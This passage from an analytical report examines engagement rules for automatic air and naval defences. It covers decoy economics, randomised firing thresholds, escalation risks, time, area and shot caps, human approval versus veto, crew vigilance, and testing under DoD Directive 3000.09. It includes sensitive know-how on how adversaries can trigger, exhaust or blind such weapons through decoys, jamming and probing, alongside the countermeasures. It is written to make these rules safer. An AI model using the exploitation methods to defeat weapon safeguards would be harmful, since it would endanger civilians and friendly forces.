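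Even by the British estimate, there were only one and a half decoys per real weapon, so at the invented costs Ukraine should have kept firing throughout. A single wave may contain a much higher share of decoys than the monthly average. Still, these figures suggest that Russia's decoys work mainly by using up shots and attention, and less by making it rational to hold fire. British officials said the decoys were meant to saturate the radar picture and tire out air-defence crews.

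When interceptors are scarce, firing one means giving up its best later use, which can be worth far more than the interceptor's price. Suppose a defender could save an interceptor for a ballistic missile that would do damage of 100, with a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. Firing that interceptor at a drone, even one that is certainly real, prevents damage of 16 but gives up an expected 50. An engagement rule should therefore specify which interceptors the weapon may use against each class of target, and hold back a reserve for the most dangerous class.

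Ukraine's experience in mid-2026 shows how serious a shortage of interceptors can become. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*, reports that Ukraine intercepted 44 per cent of ballistic missiles in the large attack of 15 June, 17 per cent on 2 July and none on 6 July, which he takes as a sign of dwindling stocks. Decoy drones may not have caused the shortage. In 24 Kanal's *Знешкодили майже 5 тисяч безпілотників* (2026), the Air Force spokesman says that PAC-3 missiles for Patriot are constantly in short supply and that the number fired in the war with Iran could have lasted Ukraine several years.

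### Cheaper shots and later shots

Cutting the interceptor's cost from 4 to 1 lowers the threshold from 25 per cent to about 6 per cent. The attacker then needs more than fifteen decoys per real weapon before the defender does better by holding fire. At a tenth of the weapon's price each, those decoys together cost more than the weapon.

Ukraine has followed this route with small drones that hunt other drones. In Romanenko's *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (2026), the commander of Ukraine's uncrewed air defences says these interceptors accounted for 30 per cent of all destroyed Russian drones by the end of that winter. Russia then launched more jet-powered drones. *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026) reports that it launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and that Ukraine's interception rate fell. According to UA.News' *Ukraine shoots down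 up to 85% of Russia's jet-powered drones*, Ukraine stopped about 40 per cent of the jet-powered drones in July, about 60 per cent in August and up to 85 per cent on some days by October. General Staff figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* show that Ukraine stopped 77 per cent of them in the week of 22 to 28 November, compared with 91 per cent of slower drones and decoys.

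These rates cover every kind of air defence, but they show the difficulty a cheap interceptor faces. If it costs 1 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, the threshold is 1 ÷ (0.4 × 20) = 12.5 per cent, so firing still pays against up to seven decoys per real weapon. The larger problem is that each shot at a real weapon now has a 60 per cent chance of failing.

The price of an interceptor relative to its target affects how long each side can afford to continue. Commentators often make this comparison, and Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (2026) notes that Russia's Banderol, a cross between a drone and a cruise missile, costs a tenth as much as a Patriot interceptor. But the ratio does not settle whether to fire a particular shot, because the defender is firing to protect a power station or a block of flats, whatever the drone costs.

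A defender can also wait for more evidence, since decoys may turn back, run out of fuel or look different to a closer sensor. Suppose waiting lets the defender rule out half the decoys, leaving two for each real weapon and raising *p* from 20 to 33 per cent. If having less time to shoot reduces the chance of success from 80 to 70 per cent, the threshold rises to 4 ÷ (0.7 × 20), or 29 per cent, and firing is worthwhile. If the chance of success falls to 60 per cent, the threshold is also 33 per cent and the defender has gained nothing by waiting.

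Waiting also helps against an adversary who is trying to find the defence. Suppose that switching on a hidden radar and firing gives away a position worth 6. Firing is then worthwhile only when 16*p* > 4 + 6, which raises the threshold to 62.5 per cent. A battery using that threshold would stay silent while a doubtful drone flew past, but fire if the drone turned towards something valuable. The 6 is a guess, but leaving it out assumes that the position is worth nothing.

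The line between decoy and weapon is becoming less clear. According to Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*, Ukrainian military intelligence has described a larger Gerbera with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres. When decoys are armed, the defender should estimate the average damage per object instead of the share that is "real". With the original values, a shot is worth firing when that average exceeds 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5. Four unarmed decoys and one weapon average 4, so the defender holds fire. If each decoy can do damage of 2, the average is 5.6 and the defender should fire at all five. Arming the decoys therefore makes the defender use five interceptors, though the attacker has to pay for the extra warheads.

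### Secret, varied and random rules

Thresholds become harder to keep secret the more a weapon is used. In Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026), the analyst Thomas Withington says that Russia's air defences "by and large have given up their secrets" after years of fighting, and that Ukraine has used what it learned to find gaps. Commanders therefore have to change the rules as well as hide them.

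Suppose a ship starts its warning procedure when a drone comes within 5 kilometres. An observer who has learned the distance can film from 5.1 kilometres every day. If the crew pick a random distance between 4 and 8 kilometres each morning, a drone at 5.1 kilometres will be inside the boundary on about 72 per cent of days. To be sure of avoiding a response, the drone has to stay beyond 8 kilometres.

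Security games, a branch of game theory, apply the same idea to guards who cannot protect everything. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using one in 2007 to randomise checkpoints and dog patrols. To apply the idea to decoys, suppose the attacker can spend a fixed budget on either one real weapon or ten decoys, and the defender cannot tell a decoy from a real weapon. With the original costs, the defender's expected losses are as follows.

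| Defender's policy | One real weapon | Ten decoys | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at everything | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| Never fire | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Fire at a random 38% of objects | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

An attacker will send decoys if it knows the defender always fires, and real weapons if it knows the defender never fires. If the defender fires at random 38 per cent of the time, the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over the other. This works even if the attacker knows the percentage, as long as nobody can predict each decision to fire.

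The result is hard to accept in practice because the defender would not fire at 62 per cent of the real weapons. A commander would have to tell the families of the dead that the battery could have fired but did not because of a random draw. The calculation also assumes that the defender never learns anything about an individual object, but a predicted impact on a hospital should override the draw.

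Randomising how the defence responds is easier to justify than randomising whether it protects people. Suppose six batteries can reach a probing drone, and a computer picks one at random to track it and, if necessary, fire. Each probe then exposes one battery instead of six, and that battery can move before the next attack. The people below get the same protection, provided all six batteries have an equally good shot.

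Secrecy and randomness also make a weapon less predictable for its own side. Friendly pilots need to know which flight paths are safe, and a crew that can't predict how its weapon will respond will find it harder to notice a fault. So the people running the weapon should know each day's settings, and the conditions that protect friendly and civilian craft should never vary at random. Investigators also need a record of every random draw, or they won't be able to tell which rule was in force when something went wrong.

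If a rule has five conditions with four possible settings each, legal reviewers may have to consider 4⁵ = 1,024 versions of it. Rule 7 allows a shot only when every condition holds, so tightening a condition can remove shots but never add them. Reviewers can therefore look for unlawful shots in the loosest version, and commanders can look for missed attackers in the tightest. This shortcut fails if a change loosens one condition while tightening another, or if several rules interact.

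Deterrence is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because people need to know about a limit to respect it. In May 2020, after Iranian boats had repeatedly come close to American ships in the Gulf, the US Navy issued a public notice that vessels should stay at least 100 metres away and that it might treat armed vessels coming closer as a threat. The notice gave innocent sailors a clear instruction, but it also let potential attackers infer that 110 metres was probably safe. It did not prevent every close approach. In April 2021, Iranian boats came within about 62 metres of two American vessels, one of which fired warning shots.

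The American crew could choose warning shots because the notice said the Navy might treat a vessel as a threat. If a computer had fired at everything inside 100 metres, an adversary would have known from the notice exactly how to cause a shooting. A defender can publish the distance at which warnings begin and keep the conditions for lethal fire secret. The published boundary should leave an innocent craft enough room to make a mistake and turn away.

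### Whether automatic fire can start a war

An adversary may provoke the weapon into firing to gain a pretext for retaliation. If the adversary's response is also automatic, the exchange of fire can continue without either government deciding to escalate. Paul Scharre, who wrote about the Aegis doctrine statements, calls this a "flash war". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares it with flash crashes in financial markets, where trading programs react to one another in milliseconds and prices collapse before people can intervene. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading, but two armed forces in combat have no agreed way to pause the fighting. Scharre also argues that competition pushes both sides to make decisions faster, and that an officer told to defend the ship but "don't start a war" can act sensibly on that instruction. A computer may fail to account for the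 consequences of firing.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes flash wars as one of several destabilising effects that writers on military AI predict. There is little direct evidence, but RAND researchers led by Yuna Huh Wong explored the problem with a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and changed the systems' level of autonomy during the conflict to signal resolve. The systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

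The game shows one way escalation could happen, but it cannot establish how likely that is. RAND called the study exploratory. An article in War on the Rocks argues for analytic wargames, which researchers design like experiments and run many times with controlled variables, so that they don't have to rely on anecdote. A better test would give some groups automatic systems and others slower, human-controlled ones, then compare how often the same false alarm led to an attack.

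The comparison with markets has weaknesses too. A trade takes a fraction of a second, but a missile may need minutes to reach its target, and launchers run out of missiles. Navies have had automatic defences since the 1980s, and these have not started a war, although Scharre points out that forces have seldom used the automatic modes in combat. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that people may over-trust AI less as they gain experience. It argues that stability between nuclear powers will depend fundamentally on whether each could still retaliate after being attacked. A state that could still retaliate has time to wait before responding, so it has less reason to leave the decision to a machine.

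A weapon's response to an alarm matters at least as much as its speed. In an invented example, two countries have computers that answer each incoming missile by launching two at the other side, and each missile has a 60 per cent chance of triggering such a reply. Each missile then leads to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 more on average, so the tenth round of replies averages about six missiles. Now suppose that both computers may only intercept, with two interceptors per target, and that each interceptor has a 2 per cent chance of being mistaken for an attack and drawing the same response. Each launch then leads to an average of 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 more, so the exchange almost always ends at once.

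### Intercepting automatically, retaliating by decision

This arithmetic supports letting the computer stop an incoming weapon while leaving any strike on its launcher to people. The two actions also require different information. To intercept a missile, the defender has to know that it is about to hit something, while striking back requires knowing who launched it, on whose orders, and who is near the launcher now. Radar can sometimes locate the launch point, but it cannot show whether an ally fired by mistake or an adversary chose a site beside a hospital to provoke a strike there. The Iraqi pilot who hit the USS Stark may not have known that his target was American, but the crew would not have needed to know his motives to stop his missiles.

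A limit of this kind could apply to every engagement rule on a ship:

```
AUTOMATIC      intercept a missile, shell or uncrewed drone
               predicted to hit the defended area
PERSON ONLY    fire at any craft that may have people aboard;
               strike any launcher, radar or base
UNKNOWN        if the object may be crewed: alert the crew,
               do not fire automatically
```

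The third line deals with jets like the Su-24s that flew past the USS Donald Cook. Such jets meet Rule 7's tests, so in peacetime the ship would need further evidence before firing automatically, such as a radar track showing the object separating from an aircraft. If the ship did not detect a missile's launch, it may therefore have to wait for a person to decide whether to fire. During a mass attack, a commander could remove the third line for a sector that friendly and civilian aircraft had left.

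Interception can still look like an attack, because some air-defence missiles can also hit targets on the surface. Russia, for example, has fired S-300s at Ukrainian cities. A neighbour that sees such a missile heading for its border may respond before it knows what the missile is for. Batteries near a border can reduce this danger by firing along paths that stay over their own territory where possible, and by setting interceptors to self-destruct before crossing it.

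The main objection to requiring an officer's approval for a return strike is that launchers move. A crew that can fire and drive away within five minutes may attack again the next day if the defender spends those minutes looking for an authorised officer. Commanders can shorten the delay by having the computer calculate the launch point, check it against known civilian sites and prepare a strike for approval. They can also delegate approval to an officer on watch, particularly once a war has begun and the enemy's launchers are already lawful targets. Some launchers will still escape, but that is easier to accept when the interceptors have stopped the first missile, because the defender then has time to find out who fired it.

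## Limiting the harm of a wrong engagement

Even if people decide on every return strike, an automatic interceptor can hit the wrong target. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the Pentagon's definition of weapon "failure" includes jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as software errors and human mistakes. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it was preventing foreign manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm".

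Drafters should assume that the weapon will sometimes fire wrongly and set limits that contain the damage. These limits should depend as little as possible on the data that caused the error. A false track can satisfy every condition about speed and course, but limits on elapsed time or the number of missiles fired still hold because the track cannot change either count.

### Limits on place and time

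*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes how the United States restricted its earlier autonomous weapons. Each could attack only targets in an approved library, within a set area and for a set time. The Pentagon developed one such weapon, LOCAAS, to search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially if the search covered a larger area or lasted longer.

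The expected number of false matches is proportional to the area a weapon covers multiplied by the time it is active. Suppose that innocent craft match a rule 0.02 times an hour in every 100 square kilometres (an invented rate). A weapon that covers 500 square kilometres for 12 hours would average 0.02 × 5 × 12 = 1.2 false matches, while one that covers 100 square kilometres for 2 hours would average 0.04.

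The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for input. The directive leaves the specific limits to the commander.

An adversary can wait for a time limit to expire. If Rule 7 lapses at 18:00 every day, the best moment to attack is 18:01. Commanders can vary the hour or stagger the limits so that one ship is always covered. The captain should be able to renew the rule on board, because an attacker could jam a renewal sent by radio.

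No-fire sectors are harder to set when the thing they protect moves. On 25 February 1991, Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the battleship USS Missouri, which launched chaff, a cloud of metal-coated strips that reflects radar. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx gun in automatic target-acquisition mode. According to the Pentagon's later report on depleted uranium in the Gulf War, the gun locked onto the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri without injuring anyone.

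A fixed stop can keep a gun from hitting its own ship, but to protect the Missouri, the Jarrett's gun needed a no-fire sector that moved with the Missouri. That sector must widen as the last position report ages. Suppose a friendly ship 4 kilometres away can move at 15 metres per second. After 20 seconds it may be anywhere within 300 metres of its reported position, which blocks about 9 degrees of the gun's arc. After three minutes the distance is 2,700 metres and the blocked arc is about 85 degrees. An attacker who jams the position reports for three minutes can close off nearly a quarter of the horizon and send a missile through it. The firing ship can track the friendly ship with its own radar, which needs no radio link, and another ship can cover the blocked sector from a different angle.

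### Limits on targets and shots

US policy comes close to restricting automatic fire to uncrewed targets. The 2012 directive let supervised weapons defend ships and bases automatically but barred them from selecting people as targets. The 2023 version exempts such defences from senior review if they select "materiel targets". A crewed aircraft is also materiel, so this condition protects pilots less than one limited to uncrewed targets would.

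A ban on automatic fire at crewed aircraft also depends on correct classification. It would not have stopped Patriot from shooting down two aircraft in 2003, because the computer classed both as missiles. An adversary can exploit the ban by attacking with crewed aircraft, or by making a drone large and slow enough to pass for one. The weapon then cannot fire without approval from a person, who may be busy with the rest of the attack. The ban also does not protect people behind or beneath an uncrewed target, such as those on the battleship near the chaff cloud.

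A cap on the number of engagements works without classifying targets. If a faulty radar keeps producing false missiles, a weapon with a cap of four engagements stops after the fourth until somebody approves more. But an attacker can use up the cap by sending four cheap drones that meet the firing conditions, then send the real missile. If the crew need 30 seconds to renew the approval, the weapon still has time to engage a missile detected 60 seconds away, but not one detected 18 seconds away.

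Setting a separate cap on engagements for each target class makes it more expensive for an attacker to exhaust the system's allowance with decoys. Slow drones use up only the allowance for slow drones, so the attacker has to build decoys as fast as missiles to use up the allowance for missiles. The system should also alert the crew when half of an allowance is gone, so that they can renew it before it runs out. A commander might exempt missiles about to hit the ship from the cap. This would protect the ship from an attack that follows the decoys, but a fault that made the system detect nonexistent missiles on a collision course could then empty the launchers.

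### Stopping a missile after launch

An operator who notices a mistake after launch may have only seconds to correct it. If an aircraft is 15 kilometres away and approaching at 250 metres per second, an interceptor flying towards it at 1,000 metres per second will reach it in 12 seconds. If the crew take 8 seconds to realise the error and press the abort button, 4 seconds remain. Gun rounds cannot be recalled. On the Gettysburg, the order to hold or cease fire took almost five minutes.

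The Army board that investigated the F/A-18 shootdown thought the battalion's tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile, and recommended a reprimand for not doing so. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crew had acted as the Army had trained them. The launch crew probably never knew for certain that they had fired at an F/A-18.

The computer could automatically keep sending IFF challenges during the interceptor's flight and abort on a valid coded reply. An attacker would need a captured transponder with current keys to exploit this. If a civilian broadcast or a voice on the radio could trigger an abort, an attacker could forge the signal much more easily. Automatic checking would not help a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed, so the crew should keep their own abort button.

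### When communications fail

A battery that loses contact with its headquarters can hold fire, continue under its last orders or switch to a narrower rule. If it is set to hold fire, an attacker can stop it from firing by jamming the link. If it continues under its last orders, jamming can keep it shooting after headquarters has tried to stop it.

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and attacking targets that an operator had not already chosen if communications failed. This rule is sensible for a weapon sent out to attack, but a base under missile attack may need its defences to work without communications.

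On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's accident investigators reported that the mobile unit had moved and that its crew had not properly realigned it with north, leaving an error of more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran's airport, but to the operator it seemed to be approaching the city. The operator tried to report the target, and the message did not reach the coordination centre. Procedure forbade firing without an order when communications failed, but the operator fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft and launched a second missile about 30 seconds later.

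This account comes from Iran, whose forces fired. A Canadian government forensic team found no evidence of premeditation, but criticised Iran for leaving its airspace open and for not giving a full enough explanation. If Iran's account is correct, it chose a reasonable response to lost communications but relied on one frightened person to carry it out. A launcher that needed an electronic release from the coordination centre would have enforced the procedure. A cap of one missile would have prevented the second launch, though it might not have saved the aircraft.

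Requiring permission to fire over an electronic link also gives an attacker a strong reason to jam the link. Beside a civil airport, it may be worth accepting that jamming can stop the battery from firing. A warship in an empty sea could instead respond to jamming by switching to a narrow rule that lets it fire only at fast, low objects about to hit it, and only until a timer runs out.

The unit near Tehran also needed a way to check its alignment without the link. A crew can point the radar at a mast or hilltop whose bearing they know, and the launcher can stay locked until the radar's reading matches the known bearing.

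### Approving a shot or vetoing it

Whether operators approve each shot or can only veto it is partly a matter of choice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the weapons company Anduril. Anduril has marketed the drone as one that an operator oversees and can interrupt, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each target.

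The difference matters most when the crew run out of time. Suppose the computer proposes ten engagements, six against real attackers and four by mistake, and a crew member who examines a proposal judges it correctly 90 per cent of the time (all figures invented).

| What the crew manage to do | With approval: attackers missed | With approval: wrong engagements | With a veto: attackers missed | With a veto: wrong engagements |
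|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine all ten | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Examine half of each kind | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Examine none | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Agree with the computer every time | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

An adversary can send more objects than the crew can examine, which moves the crew into the lower rows of this table. Attackers then get through if the weapon needs approval to fire, while a weapon that fires unless vetoed will fire at things it should have spared. This supports requiring approval for anything that may have people aboard and using a veto against fast, uncrewed weapons.

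In the bottom row, by contrast, the crew act on every proposal but change nothing, so requiring their approval gives no more protection than full automation.

It is unclear how much information a Patriot crew had time to examine in 2003. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation based on open sources, gives an officer 10 to 60 seconds to verify a launch, the expected impact point and the target's identity. The RAF board put the time at about a minute for the crew that shot down the Tornado. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at under 10 seconds. The board's and Hawley's figures may start from different moments. A crew could call up a track's speed and history in a minute, but would barely have time to read the display in ten seconds.

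Approval also prevents harm only if it applies to the right object. In June 1996 an American A-6 Intruder was towing a target over the Pacific for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri to shoot at. The ship's Phalanx gun hit the aircraft instead, and both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the Intruder had left the gun's engagement zone. Approval should therefore apply to one track and expire within seconds, and the gun should stay locked until any towing aircraft has left its range.

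### Vigilance, training and trust

After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley argued that people cannot be relied on to monitor an automatic system. Operators have little to do for long periods and gradually lose track of the situation. When something unusual happens, they notice it late and need time to work out what is going on. The problem gets worse when the system has been right for months, because the crew sees no reason to check it.

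The Army had encouraged that trust. Hawley quotes a description of Patriot's culture as "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training did not cover this. After the 1991 war the Army also cut training and put less experienced people in key positions. Its own inquiry into the shootdowns criticised "rote drills" and said that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

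Hawley's evidence comes mainly from one weapon. He was also not a neutral observer, because he had been warning about these problems since 1992. But the Army's inquiry reached much the same view of the training. By 2017 the Army had added exercises based on the shootdowns and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley still thought the training was too short and that soldiers left their posts before they became proficient.

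### Whether operators can exercise real control

In passages that Hawley quotes, the Defense Science Board called for more operator control by moving Patriot towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Army tried out a larger command post, partly because two people in a van could no longer understand the whole air picture. In a 2006 trial of this arrangement with new software, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. The trial shows that adding people and screens was not enough, but it is poor evidence against the command post itself because the crews had not received adequate training.

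In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that decades of automation have turned air-defence operators from active controllers into passive supervisors. Meaningful control, in their view, requires operators to understand how the system makes decisions and what is happening around it, and to have the time and ability to question its choices. They find that operators often lack all of these. They also argue that states have come to treat this reduced role as normal, which lowers the standard for future weapons.

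Hawley largely agrees about the operators. He says that officials have treated the requirement for human control as met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console. He also says it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. But he thinks crews can do better with long, difficult training, and he cites air traffic control and aircraft carrier decks as places where organisations stay alert in dangerous work.

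Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, objects to looking for human control in the last few seconds of an attack. He argues that a person exercises judgement by deciding to launch the attack, after which the weapon may finish it without further supervision. His example is a bomb that releases 40 small munitions, which attack within seconds. Requiring a person to approve each munition's attack would take 40 operators and might push commanders towards less accurate weapons. War on the Rocks similarly argues that describing people as "in the loop" implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons do not have.

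This reply works better for an attack than for a defence. Somebody who releases 40 munitions over a tank column has already chosen the column. The captain who activates Rule 7 has not seen any of the objects the weapon may fire at, and the adversary will choose what to send. The captain does exercise judgement, but about the area, the hours and the conditions. Those limits therefore matter more in defence, because most of the human judgement behind each shot goes into setting them.

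Bode and Watts rely heavily on accidents, which can't be used to measure how often supervision succeeds. In 2003 one Patriot battery had time to examine a supposed missile and held fire on what was actually the second F/A-18. Their criticism is strongest when crews have only seconds to decide and no information beyond the computer's display, and weaker when crews have a minute and another source of information.

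The issue is likely to become more pressing. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes revised US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisages AI starting actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Monitoring usually means having the power to veto, so Hawley's findings on vigilance apply directly.

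### Limits that work without human attention

Some limits work without human supervision. A mechanical stop keeps a gun from turning towards its own ship, a timer ends the permission to fire, and a counter stops the weapon at a set cap. An interceptor can destroy itself before it leaves a set area. These limits can fail, but a false track alone cannot defeat them unless the rule contains an exception that allows it.

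Zones around moving friendly forces, bans on crewed targets and automatic aborts also work without anyone's attention at the moment of firing, but they need correct data, so an adversary who can deceive the sensors or jam the links can weaken them. Vetoes, manual aborts and written instructions to hold fire depend on a person noticing the problem in time. They are worth having when that person has a minute to act, but a drafter should not count on them to make an otherwise unacceptable rule safe.

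Operators must also lift a limit only when they have deliberately decided to fire. The standby safeguard that Patriot crews adopted in 2003 did not meet this requirement, because preparing the launchers could also release a missile. Separate controls for preparing and firing would have let an officer do the first without the second.

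## Testing, approving and revising the rules

According to Hawley, the standby procedure that Patriot crews improvised in 2003 had a fault that one rehearsal might have exposed. Other faults take much longer to find. Drafters can run checks ranging from a desk exercise that takes an afternoon to trials with real aircraft that can take years, and it makes sense to start with the quick ones.

### Contradictions and gaps

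Rule 7 has six conditions, each of which can be true, false or unknown, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations. A short program can list them all. The weapon fires in one combination and holds in 665 because at least one condition rules out the shot. The other 63 go to the default. If the drafters left the default blank, nobody knows what the weapon will do in those 63 cases.

Rules can also contradict each other, as Rule 7 and the air-corridor rule did, or leave gaps. Suppose Rule 7 covers objects faster than 200 metres per second and a drone rule covers objects slower than 60. Neither rule covers a jet-powered drone flying at 150 metres per second. The program can find this gap but cannot determine whether it is a mistake. Light aircraft also fly at speeds between the two limits, so the drafters may have deliberately left objects in that range to the crew.

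Listing every case soon becomes impossible. Twenty rules with six separate conditions each have 3¹²⁰ combinations, a number with 58 digits.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification avoids this problem by reasoning about groups of cases at once. The drafters state a property that should always hold, such as "the weapon never fires after its time limit". A program either proves that no combination of inputs violates the property or produces one that does. Brutzman and colleagues used proofs of this general kind on mission plans.

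A proof of a rule's logic does not show that the sensors supply true inputs. Suppose a program proves that the weapon never fires more than two missiles at one target. If a radar fault makes one aircraft appear as two tracks, the weapon can fire four missiles at it without violating the proven property.

Drafters also have to choose the right property to prove. If Eyer is right about the USS Gettysburg, a system in which software faults delayed friendly replies would have passed a proof that assumed instant delivery. It would be more useful to prove that every valid reply reaches the firing logic within two seconds. Engineers would still have to test the real computer, because it may not behave like the model.

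### Replay and simulation

Replaying recorded incidents tests a rule against real data. Replaying the Vincennes tapes, for example, would show whether a new rule recommends firing at a climbing airliner. Ordinary traffic is useful too, and Aegis crews already run their doctrine statements against it with the weapons locked. But serious incidents are few, and records are sometimes missing, as they were for the second Patriot shootdown. Drafters who know the famous cases can also fit a rule to them without improving it for other cases, so somebody should hold back a few recordings for the final test.

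Replaying a recording cannot show whether a pilot would have turned away if the new rule had produced a warning a minute earlier. A simulation can include the pilot's response, and testers can run it with thousands of variations, but its results depend on what its programmers assumed. If the programmers and the drafters both wrongly assume that 95 per cent of friendly aircraft answer an IFF challenge, the simulation will not reveal the error. Testers can vary such assumptions to see which ones change the result.

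### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a weapon wrongly engages a friendly aircraft with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives, for small *p*,

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After *n* trials without an error, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3 in *n*, because at any higher rate they would see *n* error-free trials less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a weapon would shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft in the 41,000 sorties of the 2003 war, testers need about 123,000 error-free trials. Any error during the tests increases the number of trials needed.

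| Wrong engagements during the tests | 95% upper bound on the rate | Trials needed to show fewer than 1 in 41,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *n* | 123,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* | 195,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* | 258,000 |

Running 123,000 trials with real aircraft would take more than three years at 100 flights a day and, at an invented price of $10,000 a flight, cost $1.2 billion. A simulator that runs one trial a second would need 34 hours. But replaying 1,000 recorded flights 123 times each does not produce 123,000 independent trials, because the repeats mostly produce the same result.

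Testers can save effort by concentrating on the dangerous cases. If only low, fast jets with failed transponders can trigger a wrong engagement, and they make up one flight in 1,000, the target becomes fewer than one error in 41 such flights. Showing that the system meets this target takes only about 123 error-free trials. The saving depends on both assumptions. Testing only those jets would have missed the F/A-18 shootdown if, as Hawley says, the radar reported a missile where there was no object.

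Missed engagements are also hard to measure, because realistic missile targets are scarce. Even ten interceptions in ten live shots are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

All these figures hold only if the enemy produces the same mix of situations as the tests. A rule that fails in one situation in a million has an 88 per cent chance of completing 123,000 random trials without an error. An enemy who discovers that situation can create it every time, which raises the failure rate during the attack to close to 100 per cent.

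### Trials against people who want the rule to fail

Random trials should therefore be supplemented by trials in which an opposing team looks for the rules' weak point. The team should pursue each of the adversary's four aims separately, from causing friendly fire to drawing a shot that helps the adversary. It should see the result of each attempt and change its plan before the next. The team should have the full rule set in one set of trials, since an enemy may capture it, and should have to learn the rules' limits by probing in another.

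When a test team succeeds, it proves that a weakness exists and gives an idea of the time and money needed to exploit it. If a team made the weapon fire at a friendly unit after two days with a $500 transmitter, the weakness is urgent. Failure is harder to interpret, because a better team might have succeeded. After the drafters fix a fault, they should bring in new people to test the rules again, since a new team will not simply search where the first one did.

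Live trials also leave out some conditions of combat. Testers don't fire real missiles at crewed friendly aircraft, so they lock the weapon's launchers and record what it would have done. Ranges restrict jamming because it can disturb civil aviation, and the team playing the enemy may know its own service's tactics better than the enemy's.

Monitoring has to continue after the weapon enters service, because traffic, equipment and enemies change. Wrong engagements are too rare to give early warning, but near misses are more common. Suppose the tests predicted that two harmless tracks a month would meet all but one of the conditions for firing, and nine do so in one month. If the tracks are independent, chance alone would produce nine or more only about once in 4,000 months. The crew should look for a failing sensor, a new air route or somebody testing how close they can come to drawing fire.

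### US Directive 3000.09

American policy requires many of these checks. The current public text of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in January 2023, requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A fixed set of scripted targets would not meet that standard. Testing must also show that the weapon stays within the commander's limits on time and area.

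Because the directive counts spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, a weapon that fires at an airliner because of false data has failed, even if its software worked as designed. The directive's aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. It gives no number for "acceptable", so testers cannot use it to work out how many clean trials they need.

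An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. This definition seems to leave out triggering, in which the weapon may hit the kind of object its commander wanted it to hit. The definition does cover a related danger that Gallego raised in his June letter, that an adversary might trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon to get the host country to restrict American bases or overflights.

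Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Supervised defences against materiel targets are exempt from this review, including Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx in their ordinary uses. These defences still need realistic testing and legal review, and engineers must retest the software after changes to check that its safety features still work. The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

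The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required an update to the directive by 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and as of December 2026 there is no public sign that the Pentagon has revised or replaced the 2023 text. An unpublished revision is possible, since NDTV reported that the Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it.

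### Legal review of a changed rule

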